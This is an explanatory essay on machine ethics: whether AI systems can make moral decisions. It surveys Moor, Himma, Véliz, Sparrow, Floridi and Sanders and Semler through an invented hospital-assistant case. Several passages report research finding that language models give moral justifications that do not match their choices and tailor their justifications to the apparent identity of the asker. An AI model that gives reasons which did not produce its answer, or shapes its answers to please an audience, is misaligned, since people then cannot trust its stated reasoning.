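# Can an artificial intelligence be moral? Free will, reasoning from cases and emotion in machine moral decisions

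## What it means for a machine to make a moral decision

Machine ethics is a field of philosophy and computer science that studies whether machines can make moral decisions and how engineers might build machines that make them well. Its early literature dealt largely with imagined robots, but the field now also covers software in daily use. People ask chat programs whether to lie to a spouse or agree to end a relative's treatment, and self-driving cars act in situations where a wrong choice can injure someone. An artificial moral agent is a machine that makes moral decisions without a person deciding each case. Philosophers disagree about whether such a machine is a moral agent in the same sense as an adult human. The answer depends on older questions about free will, how people apply moral principles to particular cases, and what emotion contributes to moral judgement.

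Calling a machine moral can mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that its behaviour has moral effects, because it leaves somebody better or worse off. A stronger claim is that its behaviour meets moral standards, so that a good judge who saw only what the machine did would approve. The strongest is that the machine decides for moral reasons and can answer for the decision. An infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, fits the first two claims but not the third. The dose can cure or kill, and a built-in limit keeps it within good practice. But nobody thinks the pump limits the dose for moral reasons, and after an accident investigators question the nurse and the manufacturer because the pump cannot answer for what it did.

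A person can meet a moral standard without acting for the right reason. Immanuel Kant's example was a shopkeeper who charges every customer the same fair price because it is good for business, not because it is honest. Other people can often guess a shopkeeper's reasons, partly because they know from their own experience what motivates a person, but they cannot rely on that experience to judge a machine.

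### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

The usual starting point is James Moor's classification in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, used "robot" for software as well as machines with bodies.

Moor's weakest category, the ethical impact agent, includes anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. A digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. The robot jockeys used in Qatari camel racing also qualify, because they reduce the exploitation of children as riders. Moor also imagines a program that stores years as two digits. It compares dates correctly until the end of the century and wrongly afterwards, so it goes from a good impact agent to a bad one without any change to its code.

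Implicit ethical agents are machines designed with ethical considerations in mind, usually safety or security. Examples are a cash machine that checks the account and pays out the right sum, and a warning system that alerts pilots when the ground is near. Moor calls this a built-in virtue, and says that a computer has a built-in vice when a virus makes it send spam. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, add that the cash machine behaves consistently with honesty although nothing inside it represents honesty.

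An explicit ethical agent identifies and represents the ethical information in many kinds of situation, works out what to do, and finds a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor describes such agents as acting "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". His example is Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before they act. Formosa and Ryan describe a car that engineers could build now in a crude form. When a crash is unavoidable, it counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number, because it is programmed to maximise total happiness. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* reports on a robot with a "consequence engine", an internal simulation that estimates what would follow from an action.

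Full ethical agents make ethical judgements across a wide range of situations, as explicit agents do, and also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Intentionality here means that their thoughts are about things, as the belief that it is raining is about the weather. Moor's example is a normal adult human. He names no machine of this kind and expects none in the foreseeable future.

Moor lists the three features only as ones that people usually attribute to agents like themselves, and he doubts that good ethical decisions depend on consciousness or free will. A chess program lacks consciousness and still plays well, because it receives the right information and processes it properly. Some think that people need free will to overcome temptation, but Moor sees no reason why engineers could not build a robot that resists temptation from the start. The chess analogy has limits, however.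 A chess move is equally good whoever or whatever makes it, whereas the shopkeeper's fair price seems to lack something because of the reason behind it.

The line between implicit and explicit agents is also less firm than the scheme suggests. In an earlier version, *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), Moor wrote that an explicit agent would have general principles "or at least act as if it had" them, and that it might differ from an implicit agent only in degree. He dropped both remarks two years later. A machine that acts as if it had principles may only be conforming to them, and an observer who sees only its behaviour may be unable to tell. Wandmacher's broader objection to the scheme, in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency* (2016), is that the weaker "ethical agents" are not agents at all. Formosa and Ryan think "agent" is the wrong word for a kettle that can burn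 a hand, and they reserve "artificial moral agent" for the explicit and full kinds.

### Moral agents and moral patients

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, defines the term similarly, after noting that philosophers have used it to mean being subject to moral obligations, acting competently in moral matters, or being answerable to others. Adult humans usually have all three traits, but a machine can have one without the others. Moor imagines a relief robot that decides whom to help first after a hurricane, perhaps more fairly than human officials would. If it chose badly, he suggests, people could hold it causally responsible and repair it. People can do the same with a faulty boiler. Holding a person responsible involves blaming them and demanding an explanation, and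 the dispute is about whether it could ever be appropriate to treat a machine that way.

A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. A baby is a moral patient but not a moral agent, because it cannot yet do wrong. Semler notes that toddlers act, so they are agents of a kind, but they are not moral agents because they lack moral concepts. Adults are both moral agents and moral patients. Formosa and Ryan describe a common view that various moral rights require consciousness, intentionality and free will. On that view, a capable machine that lacked these could have duties but no claims on anybody. Whether a machine can make a moral decision is a question about agency, so someone may answer yes without granting the machine any rights.

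"Consciousness" in this debate nearly always means phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of experience. Semler contrasts it with access consciousness, which a mental state has when its content is available to memory, reasoning and other mental systems. Touching a hot stove involves both. Information about the heat reaches the systems that pull the hand away and remember the stove, and the burn also hurts. A being with only access consciousness might scream and snatch its hand back while feeling nothing. Semler takes access consciousness to be plainly necessary for moral agency, and the disagreement is over whether phenomenal consciousness is necessary too.

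### How a large language model produces an answer

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Software first cuts the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness that favours the more probable tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again until the answer is complete. The weights come from training, in which the network repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after errors to make the right token slightly more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as learning complex relationships and abstract features from very large datasets. Anything a model has learned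 about breaking bad news to a patient comes from this process, applied to medical textbooks as well as novels and online forums.

A network with only this training continues text and does not reliably behave as an assistant, so developers train it further. They show it examples of good answers. They also have people, or other models working from written principles, compare several answers to the same request, and then train the network to make the preferred kind of answer more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from this later training and from extra computation during use, for instance when a model works through a problem at length before it replies. Once the model is in service, its weights normally stay fixed, and whoever deploys it steers it with written instructions that it processes along with the user's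 words. The further training rewards answers that people approve of, which tests whether an answer conforms to their standards but does not show what produced it.

Such a system is hard to place in Moor's scheme because, unlike Asimov's robots, it was given no list of laws to consult, yet it adapts to situations its makers never foresaw. Because of this adaptability, Formosa and Ryan count a neural network that has learned from ethical data as potentially an explicit agent. Research on models' internal activity gives this view some support. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which a simple classifier could identify broad categories of moral concern from a model's internal activity, although nobody had trained the model to mark them. This suggests that the network represents moral features of a situation, but it is weaker evidence that those features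 decide the answer, because a network can carry information that doesn't affect its output. The same paper also cites findings that models' concrete judgements depart from the abstract principles they endorse, and that models adapt their justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking.

Researchers have terms for the difference between behaving rightly and making a moral decision, but they don't all use them the same way. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls the production of acceptable outputs moral performance, and the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons moral competence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) defines competence less strictly, as the capacity to identify and evaluate what is morally relevant and reach a fitting judgement, and requires acting for moral reasons only for moral agency. Current models can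 do well at identifying what is relevant, which is one part of this weaker standard. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), leading models wrote rubrics for the moral analysis of cases, and these captured 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in rubrics written by people.

Moor proposed to go further and ask the machine for its justifications. He thought that justifications as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers would establish the machine's competence in that area. Language models have made this test look too easy. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites a study in which people rated the models' moral justifications and advice as good as those of professional ethicists, or better. But *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) assessed 13 models on a scale of moral development that runs from appeals to punishment and self-interest at the lowest stages to appeals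 to general principles at the highest. The answers of all 13 clustered in the top two stages, yet some of the models gave these high-stage justifications for low-stage choices of action. In those cases, the stated reason is unlikely to have produced the choice.

May, who works with researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities, argues in a paper in *Nature* that current tests do not prove that a model is morally competent. The University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB) reports that he and his co-authors think moral competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. A hospital would want to know whether a model is reliable before letting it allocate organs.

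### An invented case: the father's question

In an invented case, a hospital gives its patients a bedside assistant that runs on a large language model and can read their records and answer their questions. A man in his seventies is waiting for the result of a scan. His daughter, who has his permission to see his record, reads it first and learns that he has advanced cancer. She asks the assistant not to tell him, explaining that her mother died of the same disease and that she wants to be in the room when he hears. That night, when he is alone, the father asks the assistant what the scan showed.

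The program could tell him, lie, claim not to know, or say that a result has come in and offer to call the doctor on duty. Suppose it makes this offer, and the doctors and ethicists who later read the exchange approve. The reply then had moral effects and met a moral standard, but whether the program made a moral decision is still open.

It is unclear whether the program could have chosen otherwise. Training had fixed its weights, the hospital had written its instructions, and the daughter and father supplied the rest of the text. If these together determined the reply, apart from a random draw among likely words, the choice may seem to belong to the people who set up the program. Human beings face a similar worry if determinism is true. Determinism holds that the complete state of a system at one time and the laws governing it fix all its later states. Compatibilists hold that free will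 can exist even so.

The program must also apply general duties to this case. Few people object to telling patients the truth, sparing them needless distress or listening to their families, but here these duties conflict. A rule that truth comes first would help only a little, because it would not settle whether to give the diagnosis at once to a man alone at night or to wait twenty minutes for a doctor. One could write more detailed rules, or compare his situation with others on which people agree, such as that of a patient who has said in advance that he does not want to know, or of one who must choose a treatment in the morning. Moral reasoning by such comparison is called casuistry.

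The father may not be asking for information. He may have guessed the answer and want company, or hope to hear that nothing is wrong. A good nurse might sense this before she could say how she knew. Moor thought a robot might make up for a lack of empathy by using a theory of human needs and a set of behavioural signs to infer what people grasp through feeling. It is unclear whether a program that feels nothing could see what is at stake for the father, or could only predict what a frightened man is likely to say next.

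Philosophers have taken three main positions on whether a machine could be a moral agent. The first is that a moral agent must have felt experience. *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* argues for this position on the grounds that praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can experience states such as pride and shame. Semler argues instead that a machine could be a moral agent without feeling anything, provided that it could act, possess moral concepts, and understand and respond to moral reasons. The third position judges a machine by its role among people rather than by its inner life. It resembles what Torrance (2014) calls a relationist view of moral status, as opposed to a realist one.

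## The case that machines cannot be moral agents

Most philosophers who deny that a machine could be a moral agent would deny it even if the machine behaved faultlessly, because they think it would still lack something that moral agency requires. They disagree about what that is. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a paper on large language models, lists consciousness, moral understanding, intentionality and the ability to act for reasons among the candidates. If the missing feature is one that engineers might one day build, the argument excludes only the machines that exist now.

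*A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe, 2020) reviews this debate and identifies two main arguments that moral agency requires phenomenal consciousness. One is that competent moral decisions depend on conscious states such as compassion. The other is that praise and blame serve no purpose when the recipient cannot feel pride or remorse. Someone could accept only the second, since a machine might decide well even if blaming it achieved nothing.

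### Himma: only a conscious being can be accountable

Kenneth Himma's *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* (2009) begins by defining an agent, moral or not, as something that performs acts. Dogs are agents, but trees are not, because growing leaves is not an act. Being manufactured does not by itself prevent something from being an agent. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer et al., 2020) notes that Himma even allows one being, such as a clone, to be both a natural and an artificial agent.

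A moral agent is also accountable, meaning that moral standards apply to its behaviour and others may judge it by them. Himma thinks accountability requires free choice and knowledge of right and wrong. To choose freely, an agent must at least be the direct cause of what it does. If somebody injects a man with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, and he lashes out as a result, he has not chosen to do so. Knowledge of right and wrong involves four abilities: using concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasping basic principles, seeing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in paradigm cases, where people agree on the verdict. Someone with the last ability can tell, for example, that the rule against murder forbids setting fire to a person.

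The argument then runs as follows.

1. A moral agent is accountable for what it does.
2. Only a being that can choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and apply basic moral rules is accountable.
3. These capacities, and accountability itself, presuppose consciousness.
4. So only a conscious being can be a moral agent.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise, which Semler rejects outright. Himma admits that his conditions do not mention consciousness, and he supports the premise mainly by arguing that praise and punishment need a recipient with feelings. This is a good reason to think that punishing an unfeeling machine would be pointless, but a weaker reason to think that the machine could not deliberate. A program that sets out the considerations on each side, weighs them and acts on the result has done much of what people call deliberating, and Himma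 needs a further argument to show that it only appeared to deliberate.

Judging by its replies, the hospital assistant would seem to do well on much of Himma's list. It picks out the facts that matter, such as that the father is alone and that the result is his. But suppose he guesses the truth from its offer to call a doctor and lies awake terrified. In the morning his daughter rages at the assistant, and it apologises. If the program is not conscious, Himma's view implies that her anger is misdirected, because the program could not feel shame, and that she should complain to the hospital instead.

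Himma leaves open the possibility that machines could be moral agents. His conclusion depends on whether a machine could be conscious, and Behdadi and Munthe report that he thinks one could be if it were sophisticated and humanlike enough. His argument excludes present machines only if we also assume that they have no experience, which Behdadi and Munthe found most participants in the debate do.

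### Véliz: moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves in the same way but has no conscious experience. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that such a creature would not be a moral agent. Her moral zombie gives to charity and protects the weak, and it can also insult and betray, but it feels no joy at saving a life or guilt at taking one. She agrees that one can imagine it doing good and harm, as a hurricane does harm. She thinks algorithms resemble it in a limited way, because they make decisions that people used to make, such as whom to hire, and feel nothing about them.

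According to Véliz, the zombie is not a moral agent because it lacks sentience, by which she means at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. This requirement is narrower than phenomenal consciousness, since a being might conceivably have experiences that were neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and she thinks these would not be enough.

Véliz bases this conclusion on the concept of autonomy. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly distinguishes eight meanings of the word, and Véliz sets six of them aside as irrelevant to moral agency, such as acting without human help, which a tornado also does. The other two are self-governance, which is deciding how to act based on one's own values, and reasons-responsiveness, which is the capacity to recognise reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ. Her argument can be put in four steps.

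1. A moral agent governs itself and responds to moral reasons.
2. A fact is a reason for an agent only if it matters to that agent.
3. Nothing matters to a being that cannot feel.
4. So a being without sentience cannot be a moral agent.

Véliz imagines a robot that offers to carry a woman's heavy shopping. She argues that the woman's aching arms are not a reason for the robot, because it has only an instruction, with no desire to relieve the ache and no idea how it feels. She is more cautious about the zombie. If it stops treading on someone's foot when told that this hurts, she says only that it is unclear whether it has responded to the person's reason.

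The third step rests on David Hume's view that belief alone never moves anyone to act morally, and some sentiment has to. Véliz writes that for a machine without feelings, values would be "items on a list", perhaps each with a numerical weight. She also thinks that only someone who has felt pain can understand what it means to hurt another person. It need not be the same pain, since a person who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

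Some of Véliz's supporting claims fit the algorithms of 2021 better than today's language models. One example is software that finds customers for expensive, low-quality colleges by targeting people in poor districts who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. Such software does not evaluate whether it should prey on them, and Véliz says that people can only reprogram an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. But a language model often changes its answer when a user points out a relevant fact, and it may refuse a task and give a moral objection. Véliz also claims that no machine will identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them without sentience, so she treats Moor's explicit and full ethical agents as a single category. The rubrics written by models in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* suggest that identifying ethical problems, at least, does not require sentience,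 unless the models are sentient.

Better behaviour cannot refute the central argument, however, because Véliz's zombie behaves perfectly by definition. The difficulty is that "matters" can be read in two ways. If a fact matters to an agent whenever it carries weight in what the agent does, a machine with stable priorities qualifies and the third step is false. If a fact matters only when the agent feels something about it, the third step is true, but the second now needs an argument that reasons must be felt. A tired tax inspector, for example, may treat a stranger fairly and feel nothing in particular. Véliz can reply that the inspector is still capable of feeling, and that fairness came to matter to her through that capacity. This seems right about people, but it doesn't show that reasons can matter only in this way.

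Véliz rejects two suggestions about how machines might acquire moral motivation without feeling. Some researchers expect capable systems to develop drives, for instance to protect themselves or gather resources. She answers that these "drives" are only goal-directed behaviour, with no felt urge behind them. Others say that present machines are not intelligent enough. She replies that a chess program with a moral objection to chess could at least switch itself off, and that psychopaths can be highly intelligent without appreciating morality. Psychopaths do feel pain, so sentience is not sufficient for moral agency either, but Véliz claims only that it is necessary. She adds that moral emotions such as guilt may also be needed.

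She also worries that if people treat algorithms as moral agents, those who design and deploy them will escape blame for the resulting harm and take less care. This is a reason to describe machines carefully, but it has no bearing on whether they are moral agents.

In the hospital, a nurse might offer to call the doctor because the father's fear troubles her. Véliz would say that for the assistant, his fear is part of the input and makes some replies more probable than others, and that the program does not care whether he sleeps or lies awake in terror. She thinks robots might one day have desires and values of their own, but that this would come from sentience rather than computing power and might require a body. She concedes that she cannot prove that algorithms feel nothing, just as she cannot prove it of rocks, but she puts the burden of proof on those who say algorithms feel.

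### Sparrow and Gaita: whose decision is it?

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Robert Sparrow (2021) first considers what a moral problem is, then what machines lack. He tells the story of Adam, whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will probably live another ten years in reduced health. If they stop, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam loves his father and cannot decide. A friend tells him about a phone app, trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, that very accurately reproduces the advice of an expert panel. Adam does what the app suggests and sleeps easily.

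Sparrow expects readers to find this shallow. He contrasts Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out the interest on a mortgage, and Charles, who lets a good mechanic decide how to repair his car. Nobody thinks less of Brian or Charles for this. It doesn't matter who does Brian's sum, because anyone competent would get the same answer. Following the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow argues that a moral problem is different because it belongs to a particular person. Adam can ask for advice, but the decision and any remorse will still be his. This doesn't make morality a matter of opinion, because Adam would have nothing to agonise about if every answer were equally good.

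On this view, the force of moral advice depends partly on who gives it. Someone who has sat at a parent's deathbed may have something to say to Adam, even if another person using the same words would not. The difference lies in the speaker's life and how seriously he speaks, which listeners judge partly from his face and voice. Sparrow remarks that the same sentiment can be profound from a person of great moral stature and banal on a tea towel. A machine has had no life that could show it understands what is at stake, and it has no expressive face or body. Sparrow concludes that it can advise only as a book does, by supplying information or a way of framing the problem.

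All this concerns advice, and it does not show that a machine cannot decide. Adam's mistake was to hand over a decision that was his. He would have made the same mistake if the human experts had telephoned with their answer and he had gone to bed untroubled, but nobody would infer that the experts were incapable of moral decisions. A person can also lack authority and still decide. A nineteen-year-old who has never known serious illness has little to tell Adam about letting a father die, but if her own father were in a coma, she would have to decide, and she could do it well or badly.

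At one point Sparrow does use authority to argue against more than advice. He says that because the worth of a moral statement depends on who makes it, there is no stock of ethical truths on which to train a machine, and attempts to teach it ethics from texts must fail. But this conclusion about what a learner could pick up from reading a great many moral statements doesn't follow from a premise about how much weight Adam should give any one of them.

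Sparrow separately argues that a moral decision belongs to an agent only if it makes sense to suppose that the agent might feel remorse for it. In his view, it makes no sense to suppose this of a machine, so a machine's decisions are not its own in the way that Adam's decision is his. To support the second premise, Sparrow asks whether anyone could understand the claim that guilt had blighted a machine's life, or that forgiveness had transformed it. He thinks they could only if they could tell real remorse from a show of it. People can do this with one another because they have expressive bodies and share a daily life. They normally see grief in a face rather than infer it from evidence. Sparrow argues that however much output a machine produced, people would still doubt that it reflected what was going on inside.

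Whether this argument works depends on what "remorse" means. Many people think that a being either feels remorse or does not, whether or not others can tell. On that view, Sparrow has shown only that nobody could be sure whether a machine felt it. Sparrow, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, thinks that the word "remorse" does not apply where nobody could tell real remorse from false. He adds that if a machine came to live among people and express itself as they do, it might be unclear whether it was still a machine. His conclusion is therefore hard to refute, but partly by definition, because a robot that met his standard might no longer count as a counterexample.

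Sparrow formally limits his conclusion to the foreseeable future, although he says he struggles to imagine a machine that could ever feel remorse. His requirement of an expressive face and body more clearly excludes a text-based bedside program than a future robot.

The hospital case shows how Sparrow's two arguments differ. Suppose the daughter asks the assistant whether she is right to keep the news from her father until she arrives. A nurse who had once kept such a secret and regretted it could answer with an authority that the assistant would lack, even if it used the same words. This argument from authority does not apply to the assistant's reply to the father, which was not moral advice, but the argument from remorse does. If the delay turns out to have been cruel, the daughter may regret that night for years, while the program will go on to the next patient unchanged. Sparrow concludes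 that the moral decisions here belong to the people who design or use the system. They become responsible even for situations they could not foresee, and when enough is at stake he considers this a strong reason not to use the machine at all.

### Sison and Redín: production and action

The most sweeping of the four arguments is Aristotelian. In *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, a reply to Formosa and Ryan's defence of such machines, Sison and Redín (2021) argue that a moral agent is a being that performs voluntary acts. For Aristotle, an act is voluntary when it originates in the agent's own will and the agent knows what he is doing and why. A machine has no desires, and its makers supply both its goal and its source of power. It can work out the best means to the goal but cannot understand the goal or choose another. Sison and Redín therefore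 place its operations closer to what Aristotle called involuntary acts, which result from outside force or ignorance.

They also distinguish two kinds of activity, which Aristotle called *poiesis* and *praxis*. Production, or *poiesis*, makes something separate from the maker, and people judge it by the result. A good chair is good whether a carpenter or a factory made it. Action, or *praxis*, is done for its own sake and shapes the character of the person who acts. A politician who gives money to the poor in order to be photographed has not been generous, however much he gives. Skill in production is also limited to a particular field, whereas virtue belongs to the whole person, so a chess champion can be a scoundrel. On this view, everything a machine does is production, so a machine can be useful or reliable, but it makes no sense to call it morally good or evil.

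A nurse who tells the father the truth gently helps him and also becomes slightly more honest and kind. The assistant might produce the same words, but Sison and Redín would judge them as a product, like the chair. One might object that training resembles forming a habit, since repeated correction changes what a model is disposed to say. They could answer that the developers chose the direction of that change. Parents also choose a direction for a small child, but the child can later make those aims her own.

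According to Sison and Redín, no machine could be a moral agent. They say they would readily recognise a machine with consciousness, intentionality and free will as a moral agent, but they believe these occur together only in human life. Living things have what Aristotle called a soul, an inner source of movement. Even a single-celled organism seeks food without prompting, while a machine gets each of its abilities from outside, as added code or hardware. They hold that a machine that matched a person function for function would still not be a moral agent, because it matters how a result comes about.

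Sison and Redín's conclusion that machines cannot be moral agents depends heavily on Aristotle's account of nature. They acknowledge that nobody can verify the soul empirically, and a reader can accept the distinction between production and action without accepting that only living beings act. They also objected that the machines of 2021 worked in single domains such as chess, while moral agency extends to every part of life. That objection is weaker now that a language model can answer questions about most parts of life. The claim that a machine cannot depart from its algorithm is a version of the familiar objection that it only does what it was programmed to do, and it raises the question of how far people choose their own ends.

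They hold that an agent that cannot behave badly is probably not free, and so does not act voluntarily. On this view, engineers who made the hospital's assistant incapable of lying to patients would improve it but also move it further from moral agency.

Sison and Redín can still hold people responsible when the assistant gives a bad reply. They describe a man who ignores the instructions of a self-driving car and sits in the back seat on a busy motorway. If the car crashes, he is responsible even though he did not want it to, because he freely did what made a crash likely. Managers who left the assistant alone with frightened patients at night, against its maker's advice, would be responsible for the same reason.

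## The case that machines can be moral agents without consciousness

Philosophers have argued in two ways that a moral agent need not be conscious. Some use a looser definition of moral agency that does not require a mind. Others keep the stricter definition, which requires a moral agent to act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does, but argue that a being could meet it without feeling anything.

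### Floridi and Sanders: morality without a mind

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) gives a much-cited version of the looser definition. They hold that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer chooses to take into account. A mechanic and an insurer, for example, can both describe the same car correctly without mentioning any of the same facts. At a given level, something is an agent if it is interactive (it changes its state in response to a stimulus), autonomous (it can also change its state without one) and adaptive (it can change the rules by which its state changes).

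One of their examples is Menace, a device Donald Michie built from matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. Each of about 300 boxes stands for a position on the board and contains coloured beads that stand for possible moves. To choose Menace's move, the operator picks a bead at random from the box for the current position. After a loss, the operator removes a bead for each move Menace played, and after a draw or a win, adds beads for those moves. After enough games, Menace stops losing. Somebody who watches only the games sees a player whose way of choosing moves changes, so at that level Menace is an agent. If the observer can also see the boxes and read the instructions, they see one fixed procedure for moving beads, so at that level Menace is not adaptive and therefore not an agent.

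The hospital's bedside assistant can be described in the same two ways. A nurse who sees it change its approach when the father corrects it may call it adaptive, but an engineer who knows that its weights stay fixed may not.

Floridi and Sanders then define a moral agent as an agent that can do things that cause moral good or evil. They imagine a camera on a hospital ward that shows two agents, H and W, each of which learns from past treatments and adjusts what it does. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is a human being and the other is a machine. They argue that if an observer watching through the camera cannot tell which is which, both are moral agents. Their definition does not require free will, mental states or responsibility.

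In their view, a machine can be accountable, which means only that it is the source of some good or evil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) explains that they compare machines to dogs. A search-and-rescue dog can save a life, and people can praise or correct it without thinking it morally responsible. Similarly, when software does harm, people can modify or delete it even if they cannot work out which of its many programmers, managers and suppliers was at fault.

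Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, requires more. The robot must be significantly independent of its programmers and operators. There must be no way to explain its behaviour without ascribing to it some disposition or "intention" to do good or harm. It must also behave in a way that shows it understands its responsibility to some other moral agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sullins thought that a robot would be a full moral agent if it could carry out a nurse's duties on its own and understood its role in the health system, but that such machines were some way off.

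The hospital's assistant comes closer to this standard than the robots of 2006 did. Nobody supervises it at night, and its offer to call the doctor looks like an attempt to spare the father distress without deceiving him. But it is hard to say whether this is the only way to explain the offer. A nurse might have no other explanation, while the developers could in principle trace the offer to the program's weights and the text it received.

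### The charge of changing the subject

Critics object that these definitions don't address what people usually want to know when they ask whether a machine could be a moral agent, which is whether it could act for moral reasons and deserve blame. Floridi and Sanders do not claim that it could. Himma, who thinks that only conscious beings are accountable in the ordinary sense, could accept every fact in the story of H and W and still refuse to call the machine a moral agent. Brey (2014) proposes calling the parts of a network that have moral implications "moral factors" instead of attributing moral agency to artefacts.

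Whether we call software a moral agent has practical consequences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Johnson has a worry like Véliz's, that the term draws attention away from the designers and users whose intentions the software reflects. If the hospital deletes a harmful assistant and installs another, nobody has yet explained why the first one was alone with frightened patients.

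*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* uses Floridi and Sanders's own method to argue against them, contrasting the user's view of a program with the designer's. Some programs run from a table of instructions that they cannot modify, and a designer who looks at the table can tell such a program from a human being. The paper concludes that such a program is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does.

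Floridi and Sanders can reply that moral judgement involves more than blame. Parents tell a three-year-old that hitting is wrong long before they hold her responsible for it. The reply is fair, and Floridi and Sanders' definition may suit an engineer who has to decide what to switch off. But it does not help us decide whether an unconscious machine could deserve blame.

### Semler's four capacities

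Semler keeps the demanding definition of moral agency, which avoids the charge of changing the subject. She imagines computer scientists who cannot make a robot conscious but ask a group of philosophers to help them make it a moral agent. She then considers whether the robot would have to lack any of four capacities that moral agency requires: action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. Some philosophers already accept that people can do right or wrong without being conscious of their reasons at the time. Semler goes further, because her robot is never conscious of anything.

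An action is behaviour that the agent does intentionally. On the standard theory, this means that beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Semler argues that none of these has to be felt. A woman who packs her passport for a trip to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but holding that belief doesn't feel like anything, and she may never bring it to mind. An intention is more like a plan than a sensation. Desires are harder, because wanting something often has a feel. But many philosophers define a desire by the role it plays with beliefs in producing action, and it can play that role without being felt. A teacher who wants a marker so that she can write on the whiteboard need not feel any craving for it.

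The example is less convincing when one asks why the teacher wants the marker. She wants it so that she can share what she knows, and perhaps she wants to share it because she would eventually feel fulfilled. Semler considers this and says only that it is unclear whether this chain of desires ends in a feeling. Semler's examples also all come from people who are conscious most of the time. Someone could accept them all and still deny that the robot has beliefs, on the grounds that an unfelt belief counts as a belief only because it belongs to a conscious mind.

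For Semler, having a concept means, roughly, being able to use it accurately and appropriately, which takes more than repeating words. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Someone with moral concepts should be able to tell a moral rule, such as not hitting people, from a convention about which fork to use. Concepts such as equality and democracy have no obvious connection with sensation. The concept of pain does, but people also have a third-person concept of pain, which they use when they think about somebody else's. A robot could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. It would not know how pain feels, but Semler argues that it could still know what it owed to others. She gives a similar answer to Rodogno, who claims that nobody can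 fully grasp moral wrongness without moral emotions.

Responsiveness to moral reasons has three parts, which one might call sensitivity, recognition and control. Sensitivity is the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation. Recognition is the ability to treat those features as counting for or against an act. Control is the ability to decide accordingly, so that the agent would have acted differently if the reasons had been different. An agent can have some of these abilities and lack others. Semler imagines a man who could get home quickly by taking a route on which he would injure a bystander. He might notice the bystander without counting the injury as a reason to take a longer route. Another person might know that pain is a reason to stop but fail to notice it in people's faces.

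In the hospital, the assistant shows sensitivity if it picks out the facts that the father is alone and that the result is his. It shows recognition if it treats his being alone as a reason not to give him the diagnosis there and then, and his claim to the result as a reason not to lie. It shows control if it would have replied differently had his record said he never wanted to hear bad news, or had no doctor been available until morning. However, a changed reply is evidence of control only if the changed fact was a reason to reply differently. An assistant that told the truth to patients who wrote formally and lied to those who made spelling mistakes would also be responding to differences between patients, but those differences are not reasons to lie or to tell the truth.

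This account includes nothing about how the father's situation feels to the assistant. Semler accepts that people often discover what matters through their feelings, but thinks there are other ways to get the same information. A nurse may learn that a patient is in pain by hearing him groan or by reading his notes, and either way she has a reason to help him.

### Hills on moral understanding

Someone might respond to moral reasons by following a rulebook without seeing why its rules are right. Semler compares this to the Chinese room, John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following instructions for handling the characters, without understanding a word. She therefore adds moral understanding as a separate capacity. She takes her account of it from Alison Hills, who lists six abilities needed to understand why something is so.

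Suppose that it would be wrong to tell the father that his scan was clear, because he would then plan the rest of his life around a falsehood. Suppose also that in a similar case a husband wants the staff to hide from his wife that her treatment has stopped working. Someone who understands why the lie to the father would be wrong can:

1. follow another person's explanation of why it would be wrong;
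2. explain why in their own words;
3. conclude that it would be wrong, given the fact that he would plan his life around a falsehood;
4. draw the corresponding conclusion about the wife from the corresponding fact about her;
5. give the right explanation when told only that lying to the father would be wrong;
6. give the right explanation when told only that deceiving the wife would be wrong.

Semler argues that none of these abilities to reason and explain requires consciousness. But a current language model can write answers that seem to display all six. Either such models already have some moral understanding, or the test is too easy to pass with written answers. People who explain something well usually understand it, and that understanding also guides what they do. This connection is less reliable in language models. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* found that some models give sophisticated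 justifications that do not match their choices.

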